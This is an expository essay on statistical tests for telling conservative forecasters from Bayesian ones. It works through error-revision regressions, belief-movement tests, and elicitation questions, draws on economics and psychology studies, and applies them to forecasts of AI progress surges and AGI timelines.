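Bohren and Hauser find that a single wrong model of the evidence reproduces updating with a fixed exponent at every prior. A rule that puts a fixed weight on the prior and the rest on the Bayesian posterior needs a model that changes with the forecaster's probability. But an observer who saw the apparent strength of evidence from similar quarters change over time could not conclude that the forecaster was using this second rule, because a Bayesian who is unsure of the hazard also gives each successive quarter a different likelihood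 ratio.

Augenblick and colleagues applied the equality between squared changes in a probability and the fall in uncertainty to market prices. This equality cannot settle a single case either, because it holds only on average over all the ways the surge could have gone. For the Bayesian with a hazard of 0.2, the squared changes over eight quarters of surge add up to 0.022, while uncertainty falls by only 0.008, even though this forecaster has made no mistake. An observer needs many forecasts to see the two totals match.

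### What one series can still show

A single series of forecasts can still reveal some errors. Bayes' rule never raises a probability from exactly zero, so someone who called AGI by 2035 impossible and now gives it a 20% chance either broke this rule or did not literally mean zero, perhaps because they were rounding.

Revisions in the wrong direction are also informative. If a forecaster says that fast quarters favour a lasting regime, but lowers the probability of one after a fast quarter with no other news, no choice of hazard can make the revision rational. Moving to earlier dates after both fast and slow quarters is also suspicious, because it treats opposite results as evidence for the same conclusion. Where possible, the observer should look at the probability of a lasting regime rather than the date, because a change of definition or the passage of time can move the date without any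 error by the forecaster.

Large reversals are harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating than steady drift. A Bayesian at 0.30 can give at most a 50% chance to moving next to 0.60, and a Bayesian at 0.60 can give at most a 57% chance to falling back to 0.30. The chance of four such round trips in a row is therefore below 1%, whatever the forecaster believes about the evidence. A Bayesian could have given up to a 59% chance to the conservative forecaster's whole climb from 0.30 to 0.51. Overreaction is therefore easier to detect than conservatism. Small revisions, or none, could always have come from a Bayesian who expected to learn little.

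The observer can identify a conservative forecaster who has written down enough of their beliefs. Suppose that, at the start of the surge, someone published a prior of 0.30 on a lasting regime and said that bursts have a 20% chance of ending each quarter. After four quarters of visible surge, they should be at 0.51. If they publish 0.40, their odds have risen by a factor of 1.56 instead of the 2.44 implied by their own assumptions, which gives an exponent of log 1.56 / log 2.44, or 0.5. They may reply that they now think bursts last longer. That can be a good reason if they learned something else about bursts during the year, but if they were sure of the 20%, the calculation already accounts for this burst's survival. If they were unsure, its survival could change their estimate, but they should have stated that uncertainty at the start.

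## Testing large sets of past forecasts

A single surge has only one outcome, and a Bayesian with suitable beliefs could have published almost any steady series of forecasts about it. A large set of past forecasts is harder to explain this way. If forecasters habitually revise too little, outcomes should tend to be higher than forecasts that were raised and lower than forecasts that were cut. Economists have looked for this pattern in decades of forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth.

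### The error-revision regression

The usual test compares the error of each forecast with the latest revision to it:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise

A rational forecaster who knows how the quantity behaves already takes the latest revision into account, so the slope b should be zero. Economists usually read a positive slope as underreaction and a negative slope as overreaction. For example, if b is 0.5 and forecasters have just raised a forecast by one point, the outcome will on average be half a point above the new forecast, so they should have raised it by 1.5 points.

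Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko proposed this regression in 2015. Farmer and colleagues ran it on forecasts of the three-month US Treasury bill rate from 1981 to 2019, using the average answer in a survey of professional forecasters. The slopes were 0.23, 0.34 and 0.62 for forecasts one, two and three quarters ahead. For the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of US economic growth, the slopes were close to zero one and two years ahead but about −1.5 four and five years ahead. These results are usually read as showing that the professional forecasters underreacted to news, while the Congressional Budget Office overreacted to news about growth four and five years ahead.

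The regression can detect conservatism about surges under the right conditions. Suppose an observer has forecasts from a large number of past surges, of which 25% turned out to be lasting regimes. The chance of a fast quarter was 90% in a lasting regime and 40% in a burst. Two forecasters know all this and start each surge at 25%. One is Bayesian and moves to 43% if the first quarter is fast and 5% if it is slow. The other has an updating exponent of 0.5 and moves to 33% or 12%.

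The outcome is 1 if the surge lasted and 0 if it did not. The slope of forecast errors on revisions is zero for the Bayesian. When the conservative forecaster says 33%, the surge lasts 43% of the time, and when they say 12%, it lasts 5% of the time. Their average errors in the two cases differ by 16 percentage points and their revisions by 21, so their slope is 0.76.

### Averaging people who know different things

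A positive slope can also appear when every forecaster is rational, if the regression uses the average forecast of a group whose members have different private information. Coibion and Gorodnichenko proposed this explanation for the slopes they found.

Suppose that everyone in a group expects a quantity to be 100, and it will in fact be 104. Each person receives a private estimate that is as reliable as everything they knew before, so each should move halfway towards it. The private estimates are scattered around 104 and their errors cancel in the average, so the average forecast rises to 102. The outcome is two points above a forecast that rose by two points, which gives a slope of 1. In general, if each person moves a share K of the way towards their private estimate, the slope for the average forecast is (1 − K)/K. Each person's own slope is still zero, because their revision includes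 the error in their private estimate as well as the news.

An observer would improve the group's average by moving it further, even though no member is conservative. Each member had only one noisy estimate and was right to be cautious about it, but the group had many.

Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, reproduced this effect in a laboratory. Participants forecast the current and next values of a random series over 40 periods. They knew the formula that generated the series, including its parameters, and earned money for accuracy. In some groups, each participant also saw a private signal of the current value. The noise in the signal was as large as the random shocks to the series, so a rational participant would have given the signal half the weight. Individuals overreacted whether or not they had private signals. The average forecast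 underreacted only in the groups with private signals.

Running the regression on individuals' forecasts removes this problem. In the Treasury bill survey, Farmer and colleagues found that individual slopes were smaller than the slope for the average forecast but still positive. They doubt that private information explains much here, since professional forecasters follow the news every day and can see interest rates exactly. They attribute the positive slopes to forecasters still learning how interest rates behave.

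### When forecasters are still learning

In the surge example, the forecasters knew that 25% of surges last, and 25% of the surges in the sample lasted. The next table keeps their beliefs the same and varies only the share of sampled surges that lasted.

| Share of surges that lasted | Slope for the Bayesian | Slope for the conservative forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.52 | −0.15 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.76 |
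| 50% | 0.46 | 1.57 |

If half the surges lasted, the Bayesian has a positive slope and appears to underreact. If only a tenth lasted, even the conservative forecaster appears to overreact slightly. The regression jointly tests whether forecasters use evidence properly and whether their initial beliefs about surges match the surges that followed. A rational forecaster can fail the second part while still learning.

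The dollar in the early 1980s is a case of this kind. Between 1980 and 1985 it was repeatedly stronger than forward exchange rates had implied, by around 1% a month against the German mark and the British pound. Karen Lewis asked how much of this error a rational market would have made while learning about a rise in US demand for money. In the autumn of 1981, Americans began to hold more money than existing equations predicted. The Federal Reserve's operating rules did not let the money supply rise to match, so the change should have strengthened the dollar.

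She estimated one equation for the demand for money from data before October 1981 and another from data after it. She then used Bayes' rule to calculate, month by month, how probable the new equation should have seemed. In one version, the probability stayed below 1% through almost all of 1982. It reached 21% in July 1983 and 74% in August, fell from 82% to 35% in October, and returned to 82% in November. Throughout this period, the market would have treated part of the extra demand for money as a temporary disturbance and expected too weak a dollar.

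Under cautious assumptions about how strongly expectations affect exchange rates, learning produced average errors of 0.42 to 0.50, compared with actual averages of 0.95 against the mark and 1.08 against the pound. Lewis did not observe what traders believed in 1981, so she assumed that they were almost certain of the change by mid-1984 and worked backwards, which implied an initial probability of less than 1%. When she assumed that traders also had to learn the new equation's parameters, the result was similar over part of the range of starting beliefs she tried.

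If forecasters are learning about a single change, their errors should also fade as the change becomes obvious. Lewis pointed out that errors in predicting the dollar did not fade over longer periods, so learning about one change could not be the only explanation. An observer can apply the same check to other forecasts, because a forecaster with a fixed updating exponent would make the same mistake in every new surge.

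But the errors may take a very long time to fade. Farmer and colleagues simulated Bayesian forecasters who know that the Treasury bill rate is the sum of a part that moves permanently and a part that drifts back to normal, but don't know how large the permanent movements are or how quickly the temporary ones fade. They begin in 1951 believing that most movements are temporary, with half of a typical one gone after about eight months, and update every quarter on the actual data. A second set of simulated forecasters does the same for economic growth. The table compares the simulated forecasters' error-revision slopes with those of the real forecasters.

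| Forecast | Actual slope | Slope for the simulated Bayesians |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate, 1 quarter ahead | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Treasury bill rate, 2 quarters ahead | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Treasury bill rate, 3 quarters ahead | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Economic growth, 1 year ahead | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Economic growth, 2 years ahead | 0.00 | −0.76 |
| Economic growth, 3 years ahead | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Economic growth, 4 years ahead | −1.63 | −0.78 |
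| Economic growth, 5 years ahead | −1.46 | −1.22 |

When forecasting interest rates, the simulated Bayesians underreact even more than the real forecasters did. They also share other faults with those forecasters, such as expecting higher rates than actually occurred. When forecasting growth far ahead, they overreact as the Congressional Budget Office did, though the match is rougher.

Farmer and colleagues chose the forecasters' initial beliefs to reproduce these faults as closely as possible. Their result therefore shows that a rational forecaster could have made these forecasts, but not whether the real forecasters were rational. It is only as persuasive as the initial beliefs are plausible. In defense of those beliefs, Farmer and colleagues point out that the yield on British government bonds never rose above 6% between 1727 and 1951, even during the Napoleonic Wars, so someone in 1951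 had good reason to expect a rise in interest rates to reverse. Instead, rates rose for three decades and then fell for nearly four.

They also simulated data from a process they specified, to show what determines the sign of the slope. Each row below gives the average slope over 500 simulated histories, each as long as the period from 1951 to 2019.

| What forecasters believed at the start | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters ahead | 3 quarters ahead |
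|---|---|---|---|
| Movements are about as persistent as they really are | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Movements are less persistent than they really are | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Movements are more persistent than they really are | −0.52 | −0.55 | −0.53 |

In the last row, Farmer and colleagues also made the true movements much less persistent, so the size of its result is not directly comparable with the others. All the forecasters follow Bayes' rule exactly, but those who start out underestimating persistence appear to underreact, and those who start out overestimating it appear to overreact. After nearly 70 years of data, the forecasters in the middle row still considerably underestimated how persistent movements were. Long-run changes are hard to learn about from quarterly data because several combinations of permanent and temporary movements fit the short run almost equally well.

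A forecaster who expects fast AI progress to fade more often than it does is like the forecasters in the middle row. An observer who found a positive slope in that forecaster's record might correct the next forecast by moving it further. This correction would have helped in the past, but the slope is known only after the outcomes are in, and it can change sign if the next movement is temporary. Farmer and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, who found that adding past revisions to a forecasting model made its new forecasts less accurate, even though those revisions predicted past errors.

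### When everyone knows the rules

Forecast errors can be predictable in hindsight even if forecasters have nothing left to learn. Hajdini and Kurmann (2024), in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, study forecasters who know the economy's current state and regime, and the exact chance that the regime will change.

In their simplest example, the economy responds to a shock with a strength of 2 in one regime and 0.5 in the other. Each regime has a 70% chance of continuing for another quarter, and 90% of a shock is still there a quarter later. If a shock of size 1 arrives in the strong regime, the rational forecast for the next quarter is:

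0.9 × (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 1.395

If the strong regime continues, the outcome is 1.8 and the forecast was 0.405 too low. If it ends, the outcome is 0.45 and the forecast was 0.945 too high. Weighted by their probabilities, the errors cancel. But in a decade when the strong regime happens to continue more than 70% of the time, forecasts in that regime will on average be too low after a positive shock and too high after a negative one, so the forecasters will appear to underreact. In a decade when it continues less than 70% of the time, they will appear to overreact.

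Hajdini and Kurmann found waves like these in real forecasts. In the same professional survey, the slope for year-ahead forecasts over 1970 to 2019 was 1.01 for inflation and 0.72 for output growth. From 1983 onwards, it was only 0.11 for inflation and 0.51 for growth. When they estimated the slope separately for each ten-year window, it rose and fell considerably, which a constant tendency to underreact would not produce. In simulations of rational forecasters, ten-year slopes often differed significantly from zero when there were regime changes, but almost never without them. The waves cancel only in very long samples, and in the simple model, the 100 to 200 quarters of survey data that economists usually have were not enough.

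The analogy with AI is not exact. Hajdini and Kurmann prove that if regimes differ only in the average level of a variable, and forecasters know which regime they are in, rational forecasts can be too low or too high over a sample, but the error-revision slope will be zero. A surge in AI progress is mainly a change in the average growth rate, so in their framework it would produce a run of overly cautious forecasts but no positive slope. The slopes in the surge example arise because forecasters have to infer their regime from fast and slow quarters.

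### Comparing a slope with slopes from a rational model

If a rational forecaster's slope can differ from zero, then zero is the wrong benchmark. Hajdini and Kurmann propose comparing the estimated slope with the slopes that rational forecasters would have produced over a sample of the same length:

1. Build a model of the economy with regime changes, and estimate it from economic data without using the forecasts.
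2. Draw many plausible sets of parameters from the estimates, and for each set simulate many histories, with regimes that change about when they probably did in reality.
3. Let rational forecasters predict each simulated history, and run the error-revision regression on their forecasts.
4. Work out how often the simulated slopes are as far from their average as the real slope is.

They applied this to a standard model of the US economy in which the Federal Reserve alternates between responding strongly and weakly to inflation. They drew 1,000 sets of parameters and simulated 200 histories for each. For the whole period from 1970, the simulated slopes for output growth averaged −0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.21. The real slope was 0.72, which would occur by chance about once in a thousand samples. The result for inflation was at least as strong. For the years since 1983, the real slope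 for growth was still far outside the simulated range, but the much smaller slope for inflation was well within it.

Regime changes in monetary policy therefore do not explain why the average forecaster seemed to underreact over the full period. Most of the ten-year slopes were within the range that the model allowed, and Hajdini and Kurmann conclude from this that the test does not decisively reject rationality. But the allowed range is wide because ten-year windows are short, so slopes inside it are weak evidence that the forecasters were rational. The large slopes over the full period could come from conservatism, from averaging forecasters with different private information, or from a kind of regime change that the model leaves out.

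The table of slopes for 10%, 25% and 50% of surges lasting is a small version of this procedure. A Bayesian with a prior of 25% would produce a slope of 0.46 in a sample where half the surges lasted, so that slope is not evidence of conservatism, while 1.57 would be. To use the method on AI forecasts, an observer would have to estimate from data how often surges last and how long bursts run. Economists could estimate their regimes from half a century of quarterly data that included several changes of policy. If the observer has to guess these numbers for AI, a wider range of guesses will mean a wider range of slopes that a rational forecaster could produce.

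### Movement and uncertainty

Another kind of test needs only the forecasts themselves, with the final outcome added when there is one. It relies on the same equality as the study of betting and options prices, between a Bayesian's average movement (the squared changes in probability) and the average fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p). Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this equality into a statistical test for collections of forecasts. For a forecast that moves from p to p′, simple algebra gives:

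movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − p′)

A Bayesian's average p′ equals p, so the right-hand side averages to zero. If forecasts tend to drift towards 50%, movement is larger than the fall in uncertainty, as it is for someone who overreacts. If they tend to drift away from 50%, movement is smaller, as it is for a conservative forecaster.

In the running example, the forecaster gives a lasting regime a probability of 0.30 and a burst a 0.2 chance of ending each quarter, so the surge has an 86% chance of continuing through the next quarter. If it continues, a Bayesian raises the probability of a lasting regime to 0.349, and a forecaster with an updating exponent of 0.5 raises it to 0.324. If it ends, both lower it to 0.

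| | Surge continues (86%) | Surge ends (14%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian: movement | 0.0024 | 0.0900 | 0.0147 |
| Bayesian: fall in uncertainty | −0.0171 | 0.2100 | 0.0147 |
| Conservative: movement | 0.0006 | 0.0900 | 0.0131 |
| Conservative: fall in uncertainty | −0.0090 | 0.2100 | 0.0217 |

The two averages are equal for the Bayesian. The conservative forecaster's probability moves only about 60% as much as the fall in uncertainty would justify. It starts at 0.30 and averages 0.279 after the quarter, which is further from 0.5, because the forecaster responds fully when a surge ends but too weakly when it continues.

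The table also shows the result of looking only at surges that are still going. Both forecasters then become less certain as they approach 50%, so their movement exceeds their fall in uncertainty and both appear to overreact. The conservative forecaster's error shows up only when the observer includes the surges that ended in the right proportion.

The averages depend on how often surges actually end. A Bayesian who believes the hazard is 0.106 publishes the same forecasts as the conservative forecaster. If the true hazard is 0.2, both therefore get 0.0131 and 0.0217. If it is 0.106, both pass, because the conservative forecaster's two mistakes cancel. The test can therefore show that the published probabilities were too cautious and that moving them further would have made them more accurate, but it can't show why they were too cautious.

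### What the movement test can miss

Augenblick and Rabin compared their movement test with other tests on simulated series of forecasts. In one comparison, the simulated forecasters had an updating exponent of 0.85 and saw a long sequence of signals, each correct 75% of the time. With 100 series, the movement test detected the forecasters' conservatism in 63% of trials, while a test for correlation between successive revisions detected it in 14%. With ten series, the movement test detected it in 13% of trials, compared with a false-positive rate of about 6% for Bayesian forecasters.

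Several other errors affect the result:

- A person who gives the prior slightly too little weight moves too much, which can hide conservatism. In a simulation with 20 signals, an exponent of 0.95 on the prior made movement 14% too large, and an exponent of 0.85 on the evidence made it 16% too small.
- Someone who ignores a piece of evidence altogether passes, because their forecasts match those of a Bayesian who never saw it. Even a forecaster who never revises passes, as long as events to which they give 30% happen 30% of the time.
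- Random noise in the published probability adds to movement. If the noise in the starting probability has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, it hides the whole of the conservative forecaster's shortfall in the example above.
- A wrong prior is hard to detect. In simulations where people started at 60% when 50% was correct and then updated perfectly, the test rejected only slightly more often than it would for a Bayesian with the correct prior.

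The test also needs probabilities, and AGI forecasters often publish only a date. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could come from a Bayesian if the forecaster's uncertainty is unknown. For dates, the squared changes in the mean should on average equal the fall in the variance of the forecaster's distribution. Testing date forecasts therefore requires the variance at each point as well as the mean, so forecasts of the probability of AGI by a stated year are easier to test.

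Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probability judgments by 3,408 people about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% larger than the fall in uncertainty, which suggests that these forecasters overreacted or gave too little weight to what they already believed, rather than being conservative. Noise could explain this only if it had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin thought implausible. The organizers paid the forecasters for taking part, not for accuracy, which may have made them less careful.

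Forecasters who scored high on excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to score high in the second half, with a correlation of 0.23 overall and 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average. A forecaster's record on other questions may therefore be some guide to how they update on AGI, although geopolitical questions that resolve within months differ in many ways from questions about a date decades away.

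Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out when results are combined. On the betting exchange Betfair, early overreaction and late underreaction nearly offset each other, so movement was within 5% of the fall in uncertainty. A set of AI forecasts that mixed short and long horizons could pass the test for the same reason.

### Reversal on Metaculus

Critics of slow AGI forecasts often point to Metaculus, where a community forecast can drift in one direction for months. One analysis checked whether this happens in general by comparing the change in the community's median forecast on one day with the change on the next, across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If forecasters absorbed news gradually, a rise should tend to follow a rise.

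Instead, after the median rose by one percentage point, it was more likely to fall the next day. The most likely explanation is noise. On a question with few participants, one unusual forecast can move the median, and the next few forecasts move it back. Questions with more predictions showed less reversal, and those with the most showed slight momentum, with a correlation between successive changes of perhaps 0.1, estimated by eye. After adjusting for the number of predictions, the analysis found only weak signs of momentum over longer intervals.

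This is good evidence against the claim that anyone could gain by following yesterday's change on a typical question. It is weaker evidence about whether AGI forecasters are conservative. News about AI arrives over months, so a comparison of consecutive days would hardly detect a forecaster who took two quarters to absorb it. Noise on small questions could also hide momentum. The questions covered many subjects, and a median describes the crowd rather than any one person in it.

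The analysis also detects conservatism only when forecasters absorb news over several revisions. A low updating exponent leaves almost no correlation between successive revisions, which is why the correlation test did so badly in Augenblick and Rabin's simulations. Forecasters could therefore be quite conservative even though a thousand questions showed no momentum. The lack of momentum is hard to reconcile with Nordhaus's finding that successive revisions to economic forecasts went in the same direction, but those forecasts came from institutions that publish a few times a year, where gradual adjustment is more likely.

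### Enough surges, including some that ended

All these tests need many cases so that errors cancel out. In the running example, the conservative forecaster's published probabilities imply that 7.4% of surges end in the next quarter, but 14% do. Among 20 surges, that means about 1.5 expected endings instead of 2.8. Chance alone often produces a larger difference, so an observer would need one quarter from each of more than 100 surges to have about a 50% chance of detecting the conservatism.

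Following each surge for longer helps only to a point. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to use their main test only when total movement, the sum of all squared changes, is at least 3. A forecast that starts at 0.30 and ends in certainty has an expected movement of 0.21, so the observer would need to follow about 15 surges until it was known whether each had lasted. Even then, the test could well miss a moderate bias. For forecasts that start at 0.50, their more cautious method can detect too little total movement in a set of 200, but not in a set of 20, whatever the total.

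Adding forecasters does not make up for having few surges. The 3,408 people in the geopolitical data forecast only 291 events, and news about an event moved many of their forecasts at once, so Augenblick and Rabin allowed for correlation between forecasts of the same event and between forecasts by the same person. If 500 people forecast the same AI surge, their errors also have a common cause.

The sample has to include surges that ended, because those are the cases in which caution was right. Suppose the error-revision regression were run only on surges that lasted, with forecasts that all started at 25%. The outcome would be 1 every time, so each percentage point added to a forecast would reduce its error by one point. The slope would be −1 whether the forecaster was Bayesian, conservative or revising at random.

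## Questions to ask forecasters that separate the two

An observer who can question forecasters does not need to observe a hundred surges to tell a conservative forecaster from a Bayesian who expects longer bursts. The two can publish the same forecasts for years, but they assign different probabilities to the surge continuing, and the observer can ask for those probabilities. The five-step procedure below starts with that question and adds others, because each kind of answer can mislead.

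### Ask how likely the surge is to continue

At the start of a surge, the observer asks each forecaster:

1. What is the probability that the surge is a lasting regime?
2. What is the probability that it will continue through the next quarter?
3. When do you expect AGI if the surge is a lasting regime, and when if it is a burst?

If the surge continues, the observer asks again three months later. A lasting regime is certain to continue, so Bayes' rule becomes a division:

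new probability of a lasting regime = old probability / chance that the surge continues

The conservative forecaster described earlier, with a hazard of 0.2 and an updating exponent of 0.5, fails this check. They give a current forecast of 0.30 and a 0.86 chance that the surge continues, so they should move to 0.349 if it does. They move only to 0.324, which makes their expected probability 0.279 instead of 0.30. The Bayesian who publishes the same forecasts passes because they give the surge a 0.926 chance of continuing.

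An observer can use the forecaster's two conditional dates to tell why a headline forecast moved. If the forecaster expects AGI in 2030 in a lasting regime and in 2038 otherwise, raising the probability of a lasting regime from 0.30 to 0.324 should bring the mean date forward by about two months. If the mean comes forward by a year, the forecaster has also changed at least one of the two dates, and the observer should ask why.

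Rounding can hide the conservative forecaster's error, which is only two percentage points. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, only 14% of the probabilities people gave were not multiples of five. A conservative forecaster who rounds this way says 30% before and after the quarter and seems to have ignored it. Rounding three answers to the nearest five points can also create a discrepancy of up to 5.5 points where none exists. The error is larger over longer periods:

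| Period | Chance the surge lasts that long | Bayesian's probability of a lasting regime if it does | Conservative forecaster's | Conservative forecaster's expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 86% | 35% | 32% | 27.9% |
| One year | 59% | 51% | 40% | 23.5% |
| Two years | 42% | 72% | 51% | 21.3% |

Over a year, the discrepancy is 6.5 points, and rounding to the nearest five can explain at most five of those points, so the observer should also ask for the chance that the surge will still be going in a year.

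Forecasters paid for accuracy may still give inexact answers. Massey and Wu paid participants by a rule based on squared error, and they point out that shading an answer towards 50% costs little under such a rule. If the worst possible answer costs a dollar, a Bayesian who says 80% instead of 86% loses about a third of a cent on average. But this Bayesian looks exactly as inconsistent as the conservative forecaster, because 0.80 × 0.349 is 0.279.

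A forecaster who learns about the check can adjust their answers to pass it. The conservative forecaster only has to raise the chance of continuing from 86% to 93% to look like a Bayesian who believes in long bursts. So the observer should record the answers before explaining how they fit together, and preferably ask for them on different days. Changing the answer carries some risk for the forecaster, because later surges can contradict the 93% forecast.

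### Ask for the revision before the result arrives

The division above works only when the evidence is that the surge continued. For other evidence, such as a benchmark score, the observer can ask forecasters before the result arrives how likely each outcome is and what they would then forecast. For example, someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance might expect a high score with 40% probability, and say they would move to 42% after a high score and 22% after a low one. These answers are consistent, since 0.4 × 42 + 0.6 × 22 = 30. If the score is high and the forecaster moves only to 36%, they have made half the revision they said they would make.

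The comparison can also show whether a conservative forecaster knows how they update. Each row below describes someone who gave a 30% chance to a lasting regime and an 86% chance to the surge continuing. If the surge does continue, the Bayesian probability of a lasting regime is 35%.

| Forecast stated in advance | Forecast after the surge continues | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | Bayesian |
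| 35% | 32% | Conservative, without expecting to be |
| 32% | 32% | Conservative, and able to predict it |
| 32% | 35% | Bayesian in practice, but underestimates their own revision |

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts against their own earlier odds in this way. According to *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of his research, he divided the experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. When a result surprised them, foxes made about 59% of the revision that their odds called for, and hedgehogs about 19%. Some hedgehogs moved in the opposite direction. The conservative forecaster in the running example makes 49% of the required revision, so an error of that size is realistic. Hedgehogs were also more prone to hindsight effects, which is a reason to write the odds down instead of relying on memory.

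Researchers have begun to collect such answers about AI. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked eight superforecasters how likely various events were, and how each outcome would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers suggest checking, when answers start to arrive in 2030, whether the forecasters update as they said they would.

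The test needs questions whose answers would change the forecaster's view enough to measure. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the best questions available was expected to reduce a 22.7-point disagreement by only 1.2 points when it is answered in 2030. An observer could not tell whether a forecaster had made the full revision of about one point or only half of it. McCaslin and colleagues found better questions by interviewing experts about events that would change their minds and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

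A bigger problem is that people respond differently to evidence they imagine and evidence they receive. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked students about the 1992 US presidential election. One group learned whether Bill Clinton had won or lost a state, then estimated the chance of the same result in another state. A second group only supposed the first result, and a third made the estimate with no information about another state. The average estimates were 64%, 53% and 51%, so supposing a result had almost no effect. Each group had only 20 students, but two experiments with decks of cards also found that people who supposed something gave less accurate answers than people who learned it.

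Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, found the same weakness in a task with coloured balls. Some participants saw a ball and then gave the probability that it came from one of two bags. Others answered for both possible colours before seeing the ball. Answering in advance increased the average distance from the Bayesian answer by a third and made people underreact more. Most of the academic economists the researchers consulted had expected no effect or an improvement.

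Considering both outcomes side by side removed the extra bias when the two colours were equally informative, but did not help when one was more informative than the other. The surge is an example of the unequal case, because its continuing is weak evidence and its ending is conclusive. However, the bias from imagining evidence was smaller when the evidence was weaker, and the researchers did not test evidence as weak as one more fast quarter.

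Forecasters are therefore likely to update more than they say in advance they will. If a forecaster does so, as in the last row of the table, the gap probably only reflects the difference between supposing something is true and learning that it is. If they update less, the evidence of conservatism is stronger, because people usually update more than they said. A forecaster who updates exactly as much as they said may still be conservative, so the observer should also compare both answers with Bayes' rule where possible.

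Other news that arrives along with the result can also spoil the comparison, so the observer should ask just before and just after the result. A forecaster may also remember their earlier answer and repeat it to look consistent. To check for this, the observer can ask only half of a panel in advance and see whether the other half revises differently.

### Compare next quarter with the distant future

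Doubt about whether a surge will last should shrink revisions to long-range forecasts much more than revisions to short-range ones. Suppose growth in AI ability has visibly sped up from 0.43 doublings a quarter to 0.75. The Bayesian in the running example gives the surge an 86% chance of continuing next quarter, so their growth forecast for that quarter should include 86% of the speed-up. They give it only a 31% chance of still being under way in five years. The right-hand column shows someone with the same beliefs who makes only half of each revision.

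| Quarter being forecast | Share of the speed-up in the Bayesian's forecast | Share if the forecaster makes half of each revision |
|---|---|---|
| Next quarter | 86% | 43% |
| One year ahead | 59% | 29% |
| Two years ahead | 42% | 21% |
| Five years ahead | 31% | 15% |

The five-year figure of 15% is not evidence of conservatism, since a Bayesian who thinks lasting regimes are rare would give a similar figure. The next-quarter figure of 43% is harder to defend. A Bayesian would give it only if they thought the surge had a 43% chance of continuing. One more fast quarter should then multiply their probability of a lasting regime by 1/0.43, or 2.3. If the fast quarter comes and the forecaster barely raises that probability, doubt about persistence cannot explain the small update.

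The short-range question should be about the benchmark itself. A forecaster who thinks the test questions leaked has a reason not to change their AGI date, but should still expect high scores next quarter, because the leak will raise those too. Someone who predicts the scores well but keeps a late AGI date may doubt that the benchmark is relevant or that the surge will last. Neither doubt can explain why a forecaster keeps predicting scores that are too low.

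This step works only once growth has clearly sped up. In Muth's model, a fast quarter may be a one-off disturbance, and a rational forecaster revises the forecast for every later quarter by the same small amount. Anyone who applies the comparison after a single fast quarter would mistake that caution for conservatism. Several fast quarters in a row make the one-off explanation unlikely, unless the forecaster thinks permanent changes are very rare.

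### Vary how reliable and how stable the setting is

Nobody knows the hazard of an AI surge, which is the chance that it ends in a given quarter if it is only a burst. But an observer can ask forecasters about a hypothetical surge whose hazard is known. Every forecaster starts with a 30% probability that the surge is a lasting regime, and the surge continues for a year. The observer then varies the hazard.

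| Stated hazard | Bayesian | Updating exponent of 0.5 | Ignores the stated hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 32% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 40% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 77% | 54% | 51% |

A forecaster can't explain a small revision by saying that bursts last a long time, because the question specifies how long they last. The middle row alone would not distinguish someone who ignores the hazard from a Bayesian. In the other rows, that person's exponent is more than 4 in the stable setting, where bursts rarely end, and about 0.44 in the unstable one.

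People tend towards the last column, which is an extreme form of the system neglect described earlier. Massey and Wu ran three experiments to test whether system neglect produces the most underreaction in unstable settings with precise signals and the most overreaction in stable settings with noisy ones.

In the first experiment, 40 people watched for a switch from a mostly red urn to a mostly blue one, each seeing 18 series of ten balls. In the most unstable and precise setting, a blue ball should have raised the typical participant's probability of a switch by 23 points, but raised it by 12. In the most stable and noisy setting, the increase should have been six points but was two. On this measure, people underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings, with the largest shortfall in the most unstable and precise one. Practice helped a little at first, but the pattern persisted throughout the session.

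Random error could produce some of this pattern, because someone who should say 95% has more room to err downwards than upwards. In a second experiment, with 32 students, Massey and Wu therefore chose the series of balls so that the Bayesian answer was about 40%, 50% or 60% in every setting. Random error alone would then produce the same average mistake across settings. But the students still overreacted most in stable, noisy settings and underreacted most in unstable, precise ones, and 29 of the 32 showed the predicted pattern in most comparisons.

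In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned nine cents per correct answer. They changed their predictions 42% more often than a Bayesian would have. They first predicted blue when the probability of a switch was on average only 11% in the most stable and noisy setting, but waited until it was 90% in the most unstable and precise setting.

The two extremes followed the same pattern in all three experiments, but the overall level of reaction depended on the kind of answer. People mostly underreacted when they stated probabilities and overreacted when they picked a colour. Massey and Wu suggest that someone stating a probability can stay close to their last answer, while someone picking a colour has to either keep it or switch completely. An observer therefore should not measure a forecaster's exponent with one kind of question and use it to correct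 answers to another.

If the pattern carries over to AI, forecasters who trust the benchmarks and think bursts are short are the most likely to be conservative, because their beliefs imply the largest revisions. Forecasters who distrust the benchmarks and expect bursts to last for years are more likely to overreact.

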